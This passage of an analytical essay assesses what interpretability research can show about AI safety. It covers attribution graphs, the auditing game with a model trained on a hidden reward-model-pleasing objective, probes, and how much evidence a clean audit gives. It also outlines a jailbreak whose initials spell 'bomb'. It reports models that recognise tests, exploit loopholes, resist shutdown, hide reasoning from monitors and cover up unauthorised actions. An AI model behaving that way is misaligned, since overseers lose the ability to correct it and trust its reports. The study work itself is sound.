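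Their paper is a research agenda that aims for guarantees "or at least diagnostics" of when details can be ignored. The difference matters for safety because attackers choose adversarial strings, and physicists studying a magnet face no such adversary. Showing that details average out on ordinary text would therefore not give a worst-case guarantee.

### Does safety need the worst case?

The argument for requiring worst-case claims is that the most dangerous behaviour may be rare in tests but common later. Attackers search for failures, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass any number of tests. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

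However, engineers in other fields rarely prove that a failure is impossible. They build bridges to carry more than the expected load. Aviation rules aim to keep any system failure that could destroy an airliner to less than about one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this directly would take three billion hours of flying without such a failure. Engineers instead measure how often the parts fail and combine the results. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation also relies on a presumption of independence, which can be wrong because a single cause, such as volcanic ash, can stop all of an aircraft's engines at once.

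A universal guarantee may also be too strict a requirement. A useful language model probably gives a bad answer to some input, so a rule that allowed no failures would exclude every model. A proof also needs a precise definition of failure. ARC suggests using other AI systems to detect catastrophic outputs, but acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it.

The comparison with bridges and aircraft is weaker when attackers are looking for weak points, or when small changes have large effects. A steel beam bends slightly more under a slightly heavier load, so a margin of strength protects against loads a little heavier than expected. GPT-2 can change its prediction when someone replaces one word with a synonym, and it is unclear what a margin would mean for such changes. Statistical evidence is reasonable for ordinary mistakes on familiar inputs, especially if people limit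 the damage a single failure can do. Developers who need to defend against attackers need a bound that holds for every input attackers can reach, or protection that still works when the model fails.

A partial explanation can help researchers check whether two safeguards fail independently, even if it falls far short of a guarantee. Suppose a model fails to refuse one harmful request in 1,000, and a separate monitor misses one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one harmful request in a million gets past both. If both safeguards depend on the same internal feature, one trick might defeat them together, and the rate could be one in 1,000. Researchers could test for this by intervening on the feature and checking whether the refusal and the monitor's warning both disappear.

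## What partial explanations have found in large language models

People who test AI models for safety can use an incomplete explanation to find a fault nobody had noticed or to learn why a known fault occurs. They can also treat a search that finds no faults as evidence that the model is safe, but this is weak evidence if the explanation leaves out most of the model. Since 2025, researchers at AI companies have tried all three with commercial models.

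### Drawing a graph of one answer

In March 2025, Anthropic published a way to trace how a model chooses the next token of a particular text. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to that token. The first step, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), is to train a more readable substitute for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it imitates what the MLPs compute instead of rewriting activations at a single place. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP output at that layer and every later one:

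a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) contains the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ(ℓ) approximates the MLP's output. E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero.

Replacing a model's MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. Still, a graph of this replacement would often explain how the replacement reaches an answer that the original model did not give.

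Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's errors at each layer as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The corrected replacement model then produces exactly the same output as the original. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

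Once the attention patterns are fixed, features affect each other linearly. If a feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a later feature, it adds 1.5 to the later feature's input. These contributions are the edges of the graph, and the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of them. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and researchers sort them by hand into groups with names such as "Texas".

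### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

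In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. The "Texas" features and features for saying a capital together raise the score for "Austin". To check this in the original model, the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features. This made the "Texas" features less active but hardly changed those for saying a capital. They then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

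The exchange is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. But the graph also contains connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass Texas. The model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step method, so an explanation that mentions only one of them is incomplete.

Some of the other agreement between graph and experiment is weaker evidence for the graph, because the researchers hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, which guarantees that some effects before that layer will match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers, which this procedure can't guarantee.

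Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases and say even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. According to the University of Oxford, the survey by Barez and colleagues proposes judging explanations by accuracy, completeness, consistency, testability and ease of understanding. The Dallas explanation is easy to understand and passed a demanding test, but it is far from complete.

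### Explaining a known fault

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. The user gave Claude a phrase whose initials spell "bomb", and asked it to put the letters together and explain how to make one. Claude wrote the word and began to comply, but refused in the next sentence.

The graph suggests why Claude didn't refuse at once. Separate groups of features produced the letters in parallel, and nothing in the model combined them into the idea of a bomb before Claude wrote the word. The graph also linked the later refusal to features for the start of a new sentence. If refusing depends on starting a new sentence, asking Claude not to use punctuation should delay the refusal. The researchers tried this, and the jailbreak became somewhat more effective.

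That prediction supports the explanation, but a further experiment showed that it is incomplete. When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features and held the attention patterns fixed, Claude still refused, though in different words. When they let the attention patterns change in response, Claude went on complying. So the most important effect of these features works through attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed. An attribution graph shows what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended where it did.

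The graphs also can't show why something failed to happen, because they contain only active features. For example, they can't show why Claude didn't refuse as soon as it had written "bomb". The researchers compared this case with a direct request and guessed that Claude had represented both a bomb and a request for instructions, but hadn't connected them. They could make Claude refuse at once by activating a bomb-making feature at ten times its later strength. Activating features for bombs in general raised the chance of refusal to only 6%.

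*Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines a different fault, in which a harmful framing lowered a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 100% to 48.1%. Steering a single refusal feature brought accuracy back above 90%. This shows that the feature can control the fault, but the fault may start elsewhere. Similarly, successfully editing a fact doesn't show where a model stores it.

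Successfully explaining a known fault therefore supports a causal claim about the prompts tested, and that claim is stronger if it predicts something new, as the claim about punctuation did. Explaining one fault provides little evidence about whether the model has others.

### The auditing game

Faults are harder to find when investigators haven't been told what to look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective to test whether people could find such a fault. They first gave the model documents about a fictional study of reward models, which score answers during training. According to the documents, reward models have odd biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them.

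The model also began to exploit biases it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. For example, it often followed a poem with a second poem about the first. This suggests that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could study its weights and training data identified the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. The successful teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, conversations designed to make the model reveal its objective, and searches of the training data.

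In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reports that some of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability. But the game doesn't show that they needed it, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and the data included documents describing the biases the model exploited. A fairer comparison would give two groups of teams the same data and let only one group look inside the model.

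Lindsey and colleagues later examined the model's internals, this time knowing the objective. One feature for the biases was active in all 100 short prompts that they formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but in only one of the same prompts without that format. They then suppressed this feature and several related ones:

| Behaviour | Normal rate | Rate with the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
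| adds a poem about the poem | 48% | 12% |
| suggests calling the emergency services after listing law schools | 42% | 6% |
| encourages the user to vote after listing law schools | 56% | 0% |

The bias features were only part of the mechanism. When the user asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate" mainly because of other pathways that connect recipes directly to chocolate. Training had apparently produced this simple habit as well as the general objective.

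*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a newer method, the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two copies of the model under study. One copy is trained to describe an activation vector in words, and the other is trained to reconstruct the vector from that description. In an automated version of the auditing task, AI agents with this tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

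The descriptions can still be wrong, because training rewards them for helping to reconstruct the vector, not for being true. The copy that writes them is also a capable language model, so it might infer a user's occupation from the activations even if the original model never did, much as a powerful probe can compute an answer itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so.

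One confirmed case is enough to prove that a model has a fault. The investigators' explanation can be incomplete, or even partly wrong, as long as it leads them to behaviour they can verify in some other way. The auditing game also had the advantage that its organisers knew the right answer.

### When a simple probe does better

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. The team expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, because the classifier would have fewer ways to rely on accidental patterns.

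In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues on the team reported that the opposite had happened when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of data that weren't in its training set. Classifiers that used a single dictionary entry were much worse. Those that used about 20 entries fit the training data, but did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar data. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse than probes on the original activations, so the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

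This comparison favours probes because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples of it. Someone browsing an autoencoder's dictionary of features might find a fault that nobody had thought to train a probe for. The team still considers autoencoders useful for such discoveries. Autoencoders helped reveal, for instance, that models have features for whether they know anything about a person or thing.

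### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, the team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) attributes the change partly to disappointing progress. The reconstruction errors of autoencoders show no sign of disappearing. Models compensate for ablations, as the Backup Name Movers do in GPT-2, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Most existing methods also struggle when a model reasons at length or uses tools over many steps, which are now among the behaviours that matter most for safety.

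Another reason was that newer models recognise tests, exploit loopholes in their tasks and sometimes resist being shut down, so researchers can study these problems directly instead of hoping that work on simpler ones will eventually help. The team now chooses a "proxy task" that it can measure on a current model and that should indicate progress on a larger problem. It starts with simple methods, such as changing the prompt or training a probe, and tries complicated ones only if those fail.

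Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for this recognition in the model's activations. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders didn't produce a better direction, despite years of work on them.

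A rise like this is convincing only if random directions of the same size don't cause it, because Korznikov and colleagues found that random steering can also make models comply with harmful requests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also warns that side effects are hard to rule out. If random directions don't cause the rise, the experiment shows that the original result of 0% was misleading. It doesn't explain how the model recognises a test, and the DeepMind team acknowledges that the result was an application rather than a piece of understanding.

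The team wants to judge attempts at full reverse engineering by their practical results too, rather than by reconstruction error. This is a sensible way to choose between tools, but it tests an explanation only when the task requires a true one, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving the user. A task that a simple steering vector can solve doesn't measure whether anyone understands the mechanism. The team accepts that full reverse engineering might still succeed and thinks some people should continue to pursue it.

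### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move a year later. For most of its history, the team mainly aimed to break models down into interpretable parts and describe how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what he calls model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

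People may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read activations could catch some of the reasoning that models no longer write out.

Anthropic also has more misbehaviour to investigate. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what led a model to act as it did, which often depends on how it interpreted its situation. Lindsey adds that alignment training often changes a model's behaviour only in narrow contexts, so developers need better ways to predict its effects.

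Many of these questions can be answered without a complete circuit. For example, a well-tested claim about how a model represented a real company's server may be enough for an investigator to determine whether the model mistook the server for part of an exercise. Weiskopf disagrees with Piccinini and Craver about whether such a claim is incomplete without the underlying mechanism, but an investigator can act on the claim either way.

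### What a clean audit shows

In 2025, Amodei described his hope for an "MRI for AI", which would do much more than help with investigations. This scan would very likely reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with many other problems. He said he would bet strongly on having it within 5 to 10 years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He based his optimism on recent work on circuits and on the auditing game, but he also worried that very powerful AI might arrive before the scan does.

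Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, was more doubtful. In his 2025 essay "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI", he argued that interpretability should be one layer of evidence among several. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him that year, reports that Nanda saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Nanda said in the interview that models are too messy for the robust guarantees some people want, but that the field had already produced things useful for safety (quoted in *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*).

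We can put numbers on the difference between their views. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain serious fault, and that an audit would detect the fault with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has the fault becomes

0.1(1 − d) / [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9]

| Chance that the audit detects the fault | Chance of the fault after a clean audit |
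|---|---|
| 25% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

Amodei's scan would belong in the bottom row. Lindsey and colleagues put their own method nearer the top in 2025, when they wrote that failing to find a problem would be only very modest evidence of safety, because they might well have missed it. Nanda's layers can still provide stronger evidence together. If behavioural tests and an internal audit each detect half of such faults, and their misses are independent, a clean result from both lowers the chance of a fault to 2.7%.

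The hard part is estimating d. One way, based on the auditing game, is to plant faults and count how many the auditors find. But four attempts, three of them successful, are too few to estimate d precisely. Even if the four teams had been given equal access and had studied different models, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, especially if the training data describes them.

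Hendrycks and Hiscott give another reason to expect a low rate for unusual faults. They quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that people trying to explain things look for general patterns and can overlook exceptions. Auditors who label a feature by its typical uses could make the same mistake.

Doctors know roughly how often an MRI scan misses a tumour, partly because missed tumours later cause symptoms. The incidents that Anthropic now investigates could provide similar evidence about what audits miss. When a released model misbehaves, investigators can go back to its pre-release audit and check whether the cause was visible in the model's activations and whether anyone looked for it.
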